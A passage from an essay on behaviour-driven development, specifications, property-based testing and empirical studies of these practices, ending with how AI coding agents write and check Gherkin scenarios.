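With a human developer, the danger is smaller than the size of the set suggests, because the developer knows what a late fee is and would never consider most of its members. A plausible mistake is more worrying. A developer who has seen only the 40-day example might write code that charges 5.00 from 40 days onward and 0.20 a day before that. All four scenarios pass, but a reader who is 39 days late owes 7.80. Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) gives a similar case, in which a function that returns the largest distance from zero passes a test that the maximum of 1, 3 and 2 is 3. Given −5 and 1, the function returns 5, which isn't in the list.

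In these cases the library's rule determines the right answer, but the scenarios don't check it. The rule itself also leaves some questions open. Maya returns two books together, one 40 days late and the other 5 days late. If the cap of 5.00 applies to each book, she owes 5.00 plus 1.00, which is 6.00. If it applies to each reader, she owes 5.00. "No fee goes above 5.00" fits both readings. The team could add a scenario for every number of days up to a thousand without noticing the ambiguity, because each scenario would still involve only one book.

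### Forty-five pairs

Two books at once is a combination within a single feature. There are more combinations of different features. A program with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so a library program with 10 features has 45 pairs and 120 triples, and one with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

Most pairs of features don't affect each other. The late fee, for example, has nothing to do with the search for a book by title. But somebody has to spot the pairs that matter. If Maya renews a book that is already 4 days late, does she owe 0.80 now, or does the renewal cancel the fee? The example that would expose such a conflict belongs to neither feature's cards. A team that works in slices meets these questions gradually, though in growing numbers. The second slice forms one pair with what already exists, while the tenth forms 9 pairs and 36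 triples.

A general rule can cover many combinations at once. For example, "A reader never owes more than 5.00 in late fees" applies to two books, to renewals and to features the library hasn't thought of yet. The rule's answer may be wrong for some of these, but someone can object to it.

### Meyer's objection

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, has argued for two decades that this difference between instances and rules makes tests unfit to replace specifications. His fullest statement, BLOG@CACM's *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*, opens with a quiz illustrating that sample values, however many, only hint at the function behind them. A function gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the inputs 0 to 4, and most people would guess correctly that it gives 25 for 5. For 6, though, the answer could be 34, because the function could be −10 + 5*x* + |2*x* − 3| +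 |2*x* − 7|. That formula matches the square function for all six inputs from 0 to 5, but at 1,000 it gives 8,980, where the square is a million.

A specification makes a claim about all inputs, while a passing test shows only that the program works for one. A passing test therefore adds little support for the general claim, although a single failure refutes it. People can derive tests from a specification but can't recover the specification from the tests. He extends this argument to scenarios, and describes a contractor whose program passed all 15 test cases in the contract and "did little else". The company had to pay. He also watched a business owner get stuck on an insurance website because it had separate paths for employees and administrators, and she was both.

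If acceptance tests are a finite list of examples, this argument defeats Martin's claim that they can fully specify a system. The argument is weaker against what BDD teams do, because those teams also work from rules. The library had a rule on a blue card before it had any example, and the developer who replaced `return 100` with a multiplication was working from that rule. Meyer also grants, in *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, that specifications can miss cases too, though they at least require an effort to generalize. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) says that practically nobody gets a formal specification and its program right on the first attempt, and recommends specifying a little, implementing a little, trying to prove that the two agree, and repeating. A team could do that one slice at a time.

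He adds that the objection matters more when a model writes the code. Requirements have always been incomplete and slightly wrong, but they were good enough because programmers applied common sense. A generator that follows the text literally, "rightly or wrongly", may need better requirements.

Computer Things accepts part of the objection. It argues that a test is a specification, because someone can check a program against it, but an insufficient one. It's better to state the rule separately and treat examples as one of several ways to check it.

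### Adding rules to the examples

The table shows how four possible additions to a team's examples handle the two faulty fee programs and the unanswered question about two books.

| Addition | Table of agreed answers | Cap that starts at 40 days | Two overdue books |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, in words, beside the examples | A careful builder avoids it, but no test fails | A careful builder avoids it, but no test fails | Settled only if the wording includes "per book" or "per reader" |
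| Boundary cases at 1, 25 and 26 days | Fails, until someone adds the new answers to the table | Fails at 26 days | Still open |
| A contract that every fee lies between 0.00 and 5.00 | Passes | Fails when a book comes back 26 to 39 days late | Still open |
| A property that 3 or more days late costs from 0.60 to 5.00 | Fails | Fails | Still open if each generated reader has one book |

Writing down the rule is the easiest addition. Gherkin has a `Rule` keyword for this, but Cucumber doesn't check the sentence that follows it. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) measured how much explicit rules help when a language model writes the program. In the study, 72 people each built one of two small Python programs with ChatGPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's. One third wrote no specification. Another third filled in a light template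 with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and Given-When-Then criteria. The rest had to list invariants, forbidden behavior, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. On 33 hidden tests per task, the light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the longer one by 47.2%.

The researchers had sorted the hidden tests into categories such as invariants, edge cases and ties, which are also headings in the longer template, so the template pointed people toward what the tests would check. That probably inflates the difference, but it also supports the advice, because all the participants had the same task description and prompting them to think about ties and edge cases produced better programs. People without the longer template also overestimated their programs' performance by about 23 percentage points.

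The experiment then added a rule that affected the whole program, such as one barring Friday meetings from starting after 15:00. The explicit rules in the longest template limited the damage from this late change but did not prevent it. Compared with the other templates, more of its programs lost some behavior that had worked before, but each of those lost less of it.

Boundary cases are the values on either side of a point where the rule changes. The team has covered the fee changes at 2 and 3 days, but not the point at 25 days where the fee reaches the cap. In *Contract-Driven Development* (Venners, 2004), Meyer recommends testing a parameter that has limits with values close to each limit, perhaps one in the middle and a few in between. This catches a misplaced threshold with very few examples, but only at boundaries that someone knows about. In the same interview, Meyer recalls the kind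 of program that crashes because its programmers never tested it with an empty list.

A contract states what a piece of code requires and what it guarantees, and the program checks both as it runs. Most contracts are simple, like Meyer's examples that a number is positive or that a bank account is not delinquent. `lateFee` might require that the number of days isn't negative and guarantee a fee of at most 5.00. If the library leaves the check switched on, it can also catch a bad fee in a case that no tester imagined, but only once a test or a reader produces a return that is 26 days late.

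### Property-based tests

A property-based test supplies the missing inputs. The programmer states a general rule, called a property, and a tool checks it on many generated values. With fast-check, a library for JavaScript, the property from the table looks like this:

```javascript
fc.assert(fc.property(fc.integer({ min: 3, max: 60 }), (days) => {
  const fee = lateFee(days)
  return fee >= 60 && fee <= 500
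}))
```

The table of agreed answers fails almost immediately, because it charges nothing for most of those days. But a program that charged 0.60 for 3 or 4 days, 1.00 for 5 to 39 days, and 5.00 after that would satisfy this property and pass all four scenarios. To exclude it, the team has to state more of the rule: up to 2 days are free, each day from the 4th to the 25th adds 0.20, and the fee stays at 5.00 after that. Only one function fits both these statements and the 3-day scenario.

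F# for Fun and Profit's *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014) imagines a malicious programmer who does the least that will pass. Asked to add two numbers, he answers each new example with another line in a lookup table. Random inputs defeat the table, so he exploits gaps in the properties, the rules that the tests check on those inputs. When the tests require only that the order of the numbers doesn't matter and that adding 1 twice equals adding 2, he returns zero for everything. After the tester requires that adding zero changes nothing, he adds correctly when either number is below 10 and multiplies otherwise. A further property, that (*a* + *b*) + *c* equals *a* + (*b* + *c*), exposes him, and the testing tool reports 8, 2 and 10 as the smallest counterexample it found. The post says that finding good properties is the hardest part, and it still recommends examples for working with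 non-technical customers.

A property can also look adequate but be worthless because its expected value comes from the code it tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a test in an air traffic simulator that checked the width of an aircraft's holding pattern. The test computed the expected width by calling the same code that flew the aircraft. When a deliberate fault shrank the pattern by 24%, the expected width shrank too, and the test passed. The library could make this mistake by testing that no fee exceeds `MAXIMUM_FEE`, the constant in its own program, instead of the 5.00 on the librarian's card. If someone mistyped that constant as 5000, readers could owe up to 50.00 and the test would still pass.

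Researchers often measure tests by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) did this for 40 projects and found that the average property-based test detected about 50 times as many faults as the average unit test. Property-based tests still detected fewer faults in total, because the projects had far more unit tests. Canedo reports that in this study, unit tests found 1,365 of the 1,610 detected faults and property-based tests found 467. In Canedo's own simulator, a single system by one author, property-based tests caught only 3 of 366 planted faults that the hand-written tests had missed.

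Example-based and property-based tests miss different bugs. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had a language model write both kinds for 16 programs with known edge-case bugs (*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*). Each kind caught the bugs in 11 programs, and together they caught the bugs in 13. In one program, the bug appeared only for zero and negative numbers. The example-based tests included such numbers, but the property-based tests missed the bug because their generator started at 1.

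Models can now do some of the work of writing properties. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used them to test ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest. Those programs have documentation that describes what each feature should do, whereas in the library example the developer has to ask the librarian. If the property is that no reader owes more than 5.00, but the program caps the fine on each book instead, the test will fail as soon as the generator produces a reader whose overdue books add up to 6.00. The librarian then has to say whether the program or the property is wrong.

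## Did these practices work for human teams?

*Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019) noted that few researchers have measured how BDD affects the software a team produces. The one comparison it cites, with 22 developers, found that quality was 2% higher with BDD than with TDD and 5% higher than with traditional iterative testing. Differences that small could easily be due to chance in a group of that size. There is better evidence about parts of the practice, especially whether written examples help programmers understand a requirement.

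### Examples on paper

In *Talking Tests*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2007) gave 15 master's students at the University of Trento six written requirements for a library system and asked one question about each. Each student got only the text for three of the requirements, and for the other three also got Fit tables, Cunningham's format for listing inputs and expected results in rows. The researchers had deliberately put ambiguities into the requirements, modeled on ones that had caused trouble in an earlier student project.

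One requirement defined a member's number as the day, month and year of birth added together, minus the number of letters in the member's name. The students had to work out the number of a member born on 5 April '93. The correct answer, 1991, required adding the year as 1993, not 93. Six of the eight students with the table got it right, and none of the seven without it did.

Over all six requirements, the students answered 27 of 45 questions correctly with tables and 8 of 45 without. If the tables made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than once in 10,000 tries, although this calculation treats each student's six answers as independent. The tables made almost no difference for two of the six requirements. Students with tables took about half a minute longer per question, but this difference was not significant.

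These students couldn't run the tables or ask anyone what they meant, so the result gives some support to Martin's hope that a document can convey a requirement, which North doubts. But the researchers knew where the ambiguities were because they had planted them, whereas a real team has to notice an ambiguity before it can write the row that settles it. The library's team, for example, has a scenario for 3 days only because the tester asked about that case.

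In a second experiment, reported in *The Use of Executable FIT Tables to support Maintenance and Evolution Tasks* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, 2008), 13 students changed two small Java programs, one for selling coffee in an office and one for recording exam grades. Each student worked on one program with tables, which they could run as tests, and on the other with text alone. They had two hours per program for four changes, such as adding a free box of drinks for every five bought.

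The researchers tested the changed programs with a separate suite of 24 or 25 tests per program, which different people had written, so code that merely fitted the numbers in the tables would have gained little. Programs that students changed with the tables passed about 60% of these tests, and programs they changed without the tables passed a little over 40%. The students could both read the tables and run them, so the experiment can't show which helped more, though they rated both useful.

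The same group repeated the work in several forms. In *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues ran two experiments with students in Trento and Turin and again found better understanding without significant extra effort. In *Are Fit tables really talking?*, Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues ran three controlled experiments and found that programs were more correct and took no significant extra time, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the developers' experience.

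*Guidelines on the use of Fit tables in software maintenance tasks* (2008) draws on eight of the group's experiments and concludes that tables help more when the developers are experienced or the requirements are complex, and less when programmers work in pairs. A partner may already ask some of the questions that a table would answer. *Comparing Traditional and Web specific FIT Tables* (Marchetto and Ricca, 2008) analyzed a questionnaire on both kinds of tables and found that those for web systems gave developers no significant help, apparently because they were too complex.

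The finding has held up across several experiments, but overlapping teams of researchers ran them, mostly with students working on small programs.

### Can customers write the examples?

The students received finished tables, but the original plan for Fit was for customers to write them. *Executable Acceptance Tests for Communicating Business Requirements* (Melnik, Maurer and Chiasson, 2006) reports an experiment in which customers working with an IT professional could specify and check business requirements with executable tests. It also reports that an average customer may have trouble learning the technique. These findings favor a three amigos meeting over a customer working alone with a spreadsheet.

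If the customer needs a partner to write acceptance tests, the partner can easily end up writing them all. Adzic's post *who should write acceptance tests* (2007) describes a London conference workshop where several participants had noticed that developers working alone wrote tests that were too technical and focused on small tasks. Customers would then have less reason to read them.

In the University of Glasgow doctoral thesis *On the use of user interface specific domain Gherkin*, Alshammari (2025) tested whether customers find it easier to write scenarios in business terms, as is usually recommended, than in terms of screen elements. In a laboratory experiment, people from outside the software industry stood in for customers. They found the scenarios about screen elements significantly easier to write and marginally easier to understand. Software practitioners also did marginally better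 with the screen version.

This result counts against the standard advice, but it is not hard to explain. Anyone who has used a website knows what clicking a button means, while a sentence such as "Maya has a book on loan" requires the writer to decide which facts matter. Alshammari also designed the screen-level language in the comparison. The experiment measured how easily people read and wrote the scenarios, not how much work it takes to repair them after a redesign. A team may have to choose between scenarios that customers find easy to write and scenarios that still work after the redesign.

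### What practitioners report

Surveys cover real projects, but they record opinions. *Bridging Behavior and Implementation* (2026) summarizes a survey by Binamungu and colleagues of 75 BDD practitioners in 26 countries. The practitioners said that BDD helps teams write executable requirements in the terms of their own field and helps later maintainers understand the code's purpose. Other researchers interviewed 42 members of agile teams and found that BDD can improve collaboration and make requirements less ambiguous.

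Practitioners also describe a learning curve, difficulty in applying BDD correctly, and more development time and cost. As the number of scenarios grows, people find them harder to locate, understand and update. A survey of people who practice BDD tends to miss teams that tried it and stopped, so the benefits may look more common than they are.

Advocates report much larger gains. PMI's *Acceptance test-driven development* describes a team whose rework fell from 60% of its time to 20%. That raised the time left for new features from 40% to 80%, which the article counts as a doubling of productivity. The article has no comparison team and doesn't explain how anyone measured rework, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from the tests.

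### Customers left the tests to others

In an angry 2013 post about what went wrong, Martin says that the business people who were supposed to write the acceptance tests had neither the time nor the inclination. Yet companies' quality assurance departments were already writing test plans that listed each step and its expected result, then employing people to carry out the steps by hand. Martin argues that the business was therefore already writing formal tests, but running them in the most inefficient way possible. He wanted companies to put the same effort into automated tests that programmers could run before declaring the work finished.

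The programmers began writing the acceptance tests themselves. The double loop then left them with two sets of tests that failed for the same reasons, and many gave up one set. According to Martin, they usually dropped the unit tests. He considers this the worse choice because the unit tests were the programmers' own job, while somebody else should have written the acceptance tests.

Martin offers no data, but Shore had seen much the same among his consulting clients. He reports in *The Problems With Acceptance Testing* that customers weren't interested in writing examples for a tool, and often didn't understand or trust the ones other people wrote. Testers usually wrote the examples instead, so the tests no longer brought customers and programmers together.

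Passing tests didn't reassure customers either. In *Alternatives to Acceptance Testing*, Shore (2010) recalls showing them Fit tables full of green cells. They asked how they could know the programmers hadn't just written code that gave the right answers for those examples. Shore felt accused of fraud, but the question was reasonable, since `return 100` would have made the library's first scenario pass. He came to think that no tool could give customers that assurance, and that they gain confidence only from programmers who keep delivering software without defects.

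### Slow suites and broken screens

Once programmers or testers owned the scenarios, they tended to run them through the user interface. In *10 Ways to Do Acceptance Testing Wrong*, Bradbury (2011) polled readers in what he calls an informal and unscientific survey. Of those who answered, 80% ran their acceptance tests through the graphical interface, 62% tested the entire system and 35% wrote the tests alone. The survey doesn't establish how common these habits were across the industry, but it shows that the problems Martin and Shore described weren't limited to a few odd teams.

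Tests of the entire system are slow because the tool may have to start the system and shut it down for each scenario. Shore's unit tests run at hundreds per second, while his end-to-end tests take seconds or minutes each. A thousand scenarios at three seconds each would take 50 minutes, while a thousand unit tests would finish in under ten seconds. Some teams therefore run their scenarios overnight. Bradbury objects that by morning the programmer has forgotten the details of the change and takes longer to find the fault, or people begin to ignore the failures.

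Such tests are also brittle, and a small change to one screen element can force a team to edit dozens of them. Martin blames Cucumber's users in particular for connecting their scenarios to Capybara, a tool that operates web pages, which ties the tests to the part of the system that changes most. Shore adds that Fit doesn't work with refactoring tools, which can rename a function everywhere in the code at once, so somebody has to update the tables by hand.

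Copying tests makes them harder to maintain. In Bradbury's poll, 18% began each new test by copying an old one. If the library changed its free period from 2 days to 3 and twenty scenarios relied on it, someone would have to find and check all twenty. Binamungu and colleagues have worked on finding such duplicates automatically. According to *Deja Vu at Scale* (2026), their method records what the program does during each scenario and compares the recordings, so it can match scenarios that are worded differently.

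Research on maintenance is consistent with these complaints. *Given, When, Then, Again* (2026) reports that Binamungu and Maro's 2023 mapping study of published research and a 2018 field study by other researchers found the same problems: duplicated setup, brittle checks and unclear boundaries between scenarios. It also cites a 2019 study of two industrial cases in which maintenance became the largest continuing cost. Two cases are too few to give a typical figure.

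The trouble extends beyond Gherkin and Fit. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people who write specifications for AI tools and an examination of 266 software projects. It found that specifications still take effort to write, go out of date as the code changes, and are hard to trace to the code that is supposed to satisfy them.

### Keeping the conversation and dropping the tool

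Jeffries and other critics worried about regression. Shore answered that his teams already had a regression suite, because the programmers used TDD.

Shore still asked customers for examples, but no longer translated them into a format that customers were supposed to maintain. A customer might explain that the company saves up credit card charges for ringtones under a dollar until the end of the month, or until the buyer's total passes $20. Shore would then ask how much to charge Fred, who has spent $12 this month and buys a ringtone for 50 cents. Under this rule, the company would charge him nothing yet. After answering one such question, customers could usually supply more examples, and the group continued until it had covered the edge cases. The programmers sometimes put these examples directly into their own tests, but more often used them as a guide to smaller tests.

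Examples alone don't show whether the programmers understood them, so customers also tried each new feature with a programmer as soon as there was something to see. Sometimes the customers then realized they had asked for the wrong thing. A Fit table can't reveal that mistake, because it only compares the program with what the customer said earlier.

*The Art of Agile Development* (Shore and Warden, 2008) recommended automating customers' examples, but in 2010 Shore told readers to ignore that part and keep everything else. *Agile Friday* (Shore, 2010) says that the automated tests are great in the short term but become a major burden later, so enthusiastic early reports and disappointed later ones may both be accurate. *Acceptance Testing Revisited* (Shore, 2012) went further and called acceptance itself "fuzzy, social, and negotiable". Shore thought that customers should be free to change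 their minds when they saw the software, and that programmers should take responsibility for checking that it works.

Adzic's reply, *are tools necessary for acceptance testing or are they just evil* (2010), agrees that teams often leave all the writing to testers and often confuse acceptance tests with tests of the whole system. He had made both mistakes but thought teams could avoid them. He never really expected customers to write anything, but he had been fairly successful at persuading them to join workshops, and the team then turned the examples from those workshops into tests.

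In a case study hosted by Mountain Goat Software, the tester Lisa Crispin also says that the biggest benefit for her team was a shared understanding of the requirements, ahead of automated tests. But according to the same case study, automation led to some of the team's collaboration, because the testers couldn't automate efficiently until the developers got involved. A team that drops the tool may therefore also lose a reason for testers and developers to talk.

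Shore's alternative depends on conditions that many teams don't meet. His customers and testers sit with the programmers, who can ask them questions in person, and the whole team follows Extreme Programming rigorously. He concedes that automated acceptance tests may be the best option for a team that can't work this way.

Practitioners value the conversation most, but it has the least experimental evidence of any part of the method. The support for it comes from the testimony of people who have run such projects. In the controlled experiments, students got tables and had no customer to ask.

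### Small steps and test-first order

A team that gives up acceptance tests can still follow the TDD cycle, as Shore did. Researchers have studied TDD far more than BDD, but their results vary widely. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) lists 36 earlier studies, with effects on quality ranging from 39% worse to 267% better.

One likely reason is that 29 of the 36 compared TDD with a waterfall process, in which programmers write the code first and test it at the end. Programmers who switch from that to TDD start writing tests before code and also start working in much shorter steps. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers can compare TDD with iterative test-last development, in which a programmer writes a small piece of code, tests it immediately and moves on to the next piece. Only five of the earlier studies made that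 comparison.

Santos and colleagues made this comparison in 12 experiments with 411 participants from eight universities and four companies. They measured quality as the share of the researchers' tests that each program passed. Participants did slightly better when they wrote their own tests last, but the difference wasn't significant, and the choice of programming task affected quality much more. Quality fell more for professionals than for students when they switched to TDD. Nearly all the participants were new to TDD, however, so the experiments show what happens when people first try it, and we can learn little from them about experts.

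In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues studied how 39 professionals from a security company and a gaming company worked during week-long training workshops, whichever method they were supposed to follow. The participants programmed a vehicle that moves on a grid, a bowling scorekeeper and an extension to a program that recommends concerts. A tool recorded their edits and test runs and divided the work into cycles, each ending when the tests passed.

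This gave 82 usable records, each covering one person on one task. For each record, the researchers calculated the median length of a cycle, how much the lengths varied, the share of cycles that began with a test and the share spent on refactoring. They then looked for the combination that best predicted quality, again measured with tests of their own:

> quality = 77.7 − 0.34 × *length* − 0.43 × *variation* − 0.25 × *refactoring*

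Quality is scored from 0 to 100, length and variation are in minutes, and refactoring is a percentage of cycles. According to this formula, shortening the median cycle from 50 minutes to 8 adds about 14 points, while shortening it from 8 minutes to 4 adds little more than one. The formula omits the share of cycles that began with a test because including it didn't improve the prediction.

The negative number for refactoring is surprising, but the tool couldn't distinguish pure refactoring from changes that also added untested functionality. Fucci and colleagues therefore draw no general conclusion about refactoring. They advise working in small, steady steps of five to ten minutes and writing the tests first or last according to preference.

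The evidence for small steps is weaker than that advice suggests. The formula explains only about 12% of the variation in quality. Skilled programmers may both take shorter steps and write better code, in which case telling others to take shorter steps would not help. The formula also doesn't account for which task a person was doing. The concert program was harder than the other two, which may have led people both to take longer steps and to make more mistakes.

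The finding about order has better support because it agrees with the experiments by Santos and colleagues. Fucci and colleagues also cite two controlled experiments by Pančur and Ciglarič, who kept step size similar in both groups and found no evidence that writing tests first improved quality or productivity. Still, few of the professionals in the workshops consistently wrote tests first. On average, only a third of their cycles began with a test.

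All of this concerns unit tests for settled requirements. Fucci and colleagues gave participants a fixed set of user stories at the start, and they acknowledge that writing tests first might help people understand unclear requirements or discover missing ones. That is the main benefit ATDD is supposed to bring. If the library's developer had written the fee function before the scenarios, the question about 3 days might still have come up, but only after the developer had implemented one of the two answers.

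The Fit experiments don't test this either, because they compared having tables with having none and didn't vary whether the tables came before or after the code. A team has reasonable experimental grounds for giving programmers concrete examples, and a suggestive correlation in favor of small, even steps. The experiments give it no reason to insist on writing unit tests first. The case for agreeing on acceptance tests before coding still rests on practitioners' experience and the argument that a misunderstanding takes less work to correct before anyone has programmed it.

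## How are scenarios written and used when an AI agent does the coding?

In the library example, people did every job, from supplying the rules to writing the fee function. A team with a coding agent usually hands over the fee function first. Some teams also hand over the step definitions, and some let the agent write the scenarios too, so a person writes only a request like "charge for late returns".

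### Who writes the scenarios, and who approves them

XP Unconference's *Testing, Quality, and the Thinking Problem* (2025) reports on a keynote in which Farley presented acceptance tests as a new kind of programming language. People write the specification as scenarios, and the AI writes the implementation. As in his older advice, a separate layer, the "protocol driver", keeps details such as clicks out of the tests. A team can replace this layer to run the same tests through a browser or directly on the code.

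Other workflows let the agent draft the scenarios but make it wait for a person's approval. Developers share such rules as "skills", text files of instructions that an agent reads before it starts. Under sebastiendegodez's *Gherkin Gate*, the agent must write one to three scenarios, covering the main case and one or two edge cases, and must not write any tests or code until the user has approved the scenarios. Under SkillsMP's *Agent-Assisted Specification*, the agent and a person must write four documents together and resolve any conflicts before coding. Each specification covers one small slice of work, and the agent must split anything larger.

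A plugin for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, follows an approach that Martin described earlier. The user asks for a feature, such as a login with email and password, and Claude discusses it with them and helps write the specifications. According to the plugin's listing on agentskill.sh, nobody has to write step definitions by hand, because the plugin builds a generator tailored to the program's internals that produces complete tests. The user finishes one feature before starting the next, so this is incremental too, but a login is a bigger step than the library's daily rate.

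Behat, a BDD tool for PHP, comes with similar advice. An agent may draft scenarios, but a person should carefully review the sentences and the step definitions. The scenarios are then the authoritative definition of the feature, and the agent may change the program until they all pass. This implies that only people should change the scenarios.

Martin now delegates more than this. His system SwarmForge passes each task through six agents, each with its own copy of the project so that they don't disturb one another's work. Clean Coders' *Agentic Discipline 6* gives the order:

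1. The specifier turns the task into Gherkin acceptance tests and also writes a manual procedure for testing the user interface.
2. The coder writes the program, its unit tests and the code that connects the Gherkin to the program, and continues until every Gherkin test passes.
3. The cleaner removes duplication and simplifies risky code until it meets two quality thresholds.
4. The architect improves the structure of the modules and adds property-based tests.
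5. The hardener plants faults in the code and alters the Gherkin to see whether the tests notice.
6. The QA agent turns the specifier's manual procedure into scripts that operate the user interface, and runs them.

No person approves the Gherkin in any of these steps, and Martin doesn't check the code either. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing the code to the binary a compiler produces, which programmers don't review, although he trusts the AI only "within limits" and when it is "properly constrained". But a compiler follows a fixed definition of its language, while the specifier has to guess what "charge for late returns" means. If it guesses wrong about the third day, the coder will build the wrong fee, and the QA agent may not notice because it follows a procedure written by the same specifier. SwarmForge starts from whatever task it receives, so it can work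 slice by slice if somebody gives it small tasks.

Spec-driven tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro usually specify a whole feature first. Fred Hutch's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026), a post from a computational biology group, describes writing a specification with user stories and detailed acceptance criteria before any code. The group would find this far too tedious to do by hand for software with few users, so agents do it. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* recommends refining the specification in several steps instead of generating code from a single prompt.

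Amazon's Kiro, introduced in 2025, likewise turned a prompt into user stories with acceptance criteria, then into a design and a list of tasks. Its criteria took the form "when this happens, the system shall do that". Such a sentence is usually a general rule, closer to the rules on the library's blue cards than to the examples on its green ones. A rule covers more cases than an example does, but a reader can agree to "the first 2 days are free" without noticing that it has two meanings.

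### What models write when people ask for scenarios

At the conference where Farley spoke, some participants tried his approach on a banking exercise from a job interview, using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They gave the AI a technical description of the bank's programming interface and asked for test scenarios. It produced three, one for each operation, with web error codes such as 404 and 409 as expected results. A participant objected that banking has no "conflict" error, which is what 409 means.

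Another participant had already spent a week on the same exercise, going through 15 to 20 rounds with various models. None of the models' answers covered simultaneous requests blocking one another until the participant asked about it, and none included storing money as exact decimals. The group concluded that people should write the scenarios themselves.

That was one exercise with 2025 models, and the technical input may explain the technical wording, but other practitioners complain of the same problem. Vibed Lab, which also lists the Claude Code plugin, warns that AI tends to fill Given-When-Then lines with class names and database tables. Automation Panda's *BDD Gherkin Guidelines for AI Coding and Testing* also warns of vague Then lines, scenarios that cover several behaviors, and placeholder examples. It attributes these faults largely to missing instructions and offers a file of writing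 rules for the agent to read first.

Experts rate machine-written scenarios fairly highly when the model has detailed input. Rathnayake and colleagues gave three models that are now old, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, user stories and requirement descriptions from four commercial products. Six senior testers rated 200 scenarios from each model on a 1-to-5 scale, with averages of 4.06 for Claude 3, 3.79 for GPT-4 and 3.39 for Gemini. But in one prompt, the researchers asked for a single scenario covering the most important happy path, which hardly tests whether a model can find cases that people overlook.

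The ratings fell by 19% to 28% when the researchers gave the models only the user stories, and by at most 6% when they gave them only the descriptions. The ratings in this part came from another model, DeepSeek, and they are shaky. DeepSeek gave GPT-4's scenarios an average of 3.55 in an experiment with 200 of the stories and 4.63 in one with all 500, though both used the same inputs and the same type of prompt. The other 300 stories can't explain the jump, because their scenarios would have needed an average above 5. The direction of the result is still believable, since a user story contains little more information than the library's yellow card.

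Legal texts give a model more information to work from. In *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025), Claude and Llama each turned 30 food-safety provisions into Gherkin, and ten students rated the 60 results. About 94% of completeness ratings were in the top two of five categories, but the students reported occasional omissions and invented content.

Reviewers can easily miss omissions in tidy Gherkin. One provision in the study requires whole-egg products to meet a standard in another regulation and to stay within limits for egg solids, water and bacteria. Both models wrote scenarios for the limits, but neither wrote one for the standard. A reviewer would notice this only by checking the scenarios against the law.

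Siddeeq, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin*, had the small model gpt-4o-mini write scenarios for 107 requirements from four documents. By an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, 94% of the requirements resembled at least one scenario, and about 10% of the scenarios resembled no requirement. The prompt required at least one failure or edge case for every feature, but on average a third of the features had no scenario containing a word such as "fail", "invalid", "error" or "exceed". That search would miss some edge cases, including the library's 3-day scenario, so the true share of features without one is probably lower. In a blind comparison, four researchers still preferred these scenarios to those from a two-sentence prompt, rating their completeness at 4.31 against 3.50.

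All three studies mostly measure whether the Gherkin reads well and covers the text it came from. A scenario with the wrong amount can read just as well as one with the right amount, and only the librarian knows whether "Then she owes 0.20" or "Then she owes 0.60" is correct.

### From a sentence to a check

Even a correct scenario catches only the faults that its step definitions check for. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected developers' scenarios from eight open-source projects and asked agents to write the step definitions. They hid the code that implements each behavior, as if it had not been written yet. They then ran each agent's test on the finished program and on copies with planted faults. To pass, the agent's test had to catch every fault that the developers' own test caught.

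Codex running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced a passing test for 82.8% of the scenarios, more than any other combination, but met the standard for only 33.8%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced a passing test for 80.9% and met the standard for 35.9%. The passing tests from Codex with DeepSeek caught 91% of the faults on average, so a test that fell short of the standard could still be useful. If the standard allowed a test to miss up to 5% of the faults, Codex with DeepSeek would meet it for 53.9% of the scenarios.

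The agents' step definitions almost always checked something, but 78% of the incomplete tests from Codex with DeepSeek ran faulty code and still passed. In the library example, this would happen if the step definition for "Then she owes 1.00" checked only that Maya owed something.

Most of the incomplete tests fell short on details the scenario didn't specify. Often a Given line allowed several ways to set up the situation, and the agent took a shortcut that bypassed part of the program. In one project, a library for handling Word documents, the developers often start a test by opening a sample file. Among the agents' tests, 82% of those that opened a sample file met the standard, compared with 25% of those that built a new document.

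Some Then lines were also incomplete. In 25 scenarios from a blockchain project, the text names only a few fields of a response, but the developers' tests compare the entire response. Only 9 of the agents' 320 passing tests for these scenarios met the standard. One of the researchers reworded 17 scenarios of this type to require the whole response to match, and Codex with GPT-6 Luna then met the standard on 14 of them, up from 2. The researcher could write the new wording only by knowing what the developers' tests checked.

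These results support North's view that readers fill gaps in a written requirement with their own assumptions. The agents had to guess what "the response" included, which the developers already knew. In an established project, an agent could learn some of these conventions from the existing step definitions, which the researchers had removed.

The results also support Rose's advice to keep scenarios within five steps. Agents met the standard 45.8% of the time in the shortest third of the scenarios (median 5 steps) and 22.7% of the time in the longest third (median 15 steps). Part of the difference is unavoidable, though, because tests for longer scenarios have more faults to catch.

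### Agents can build programs that they can't test well

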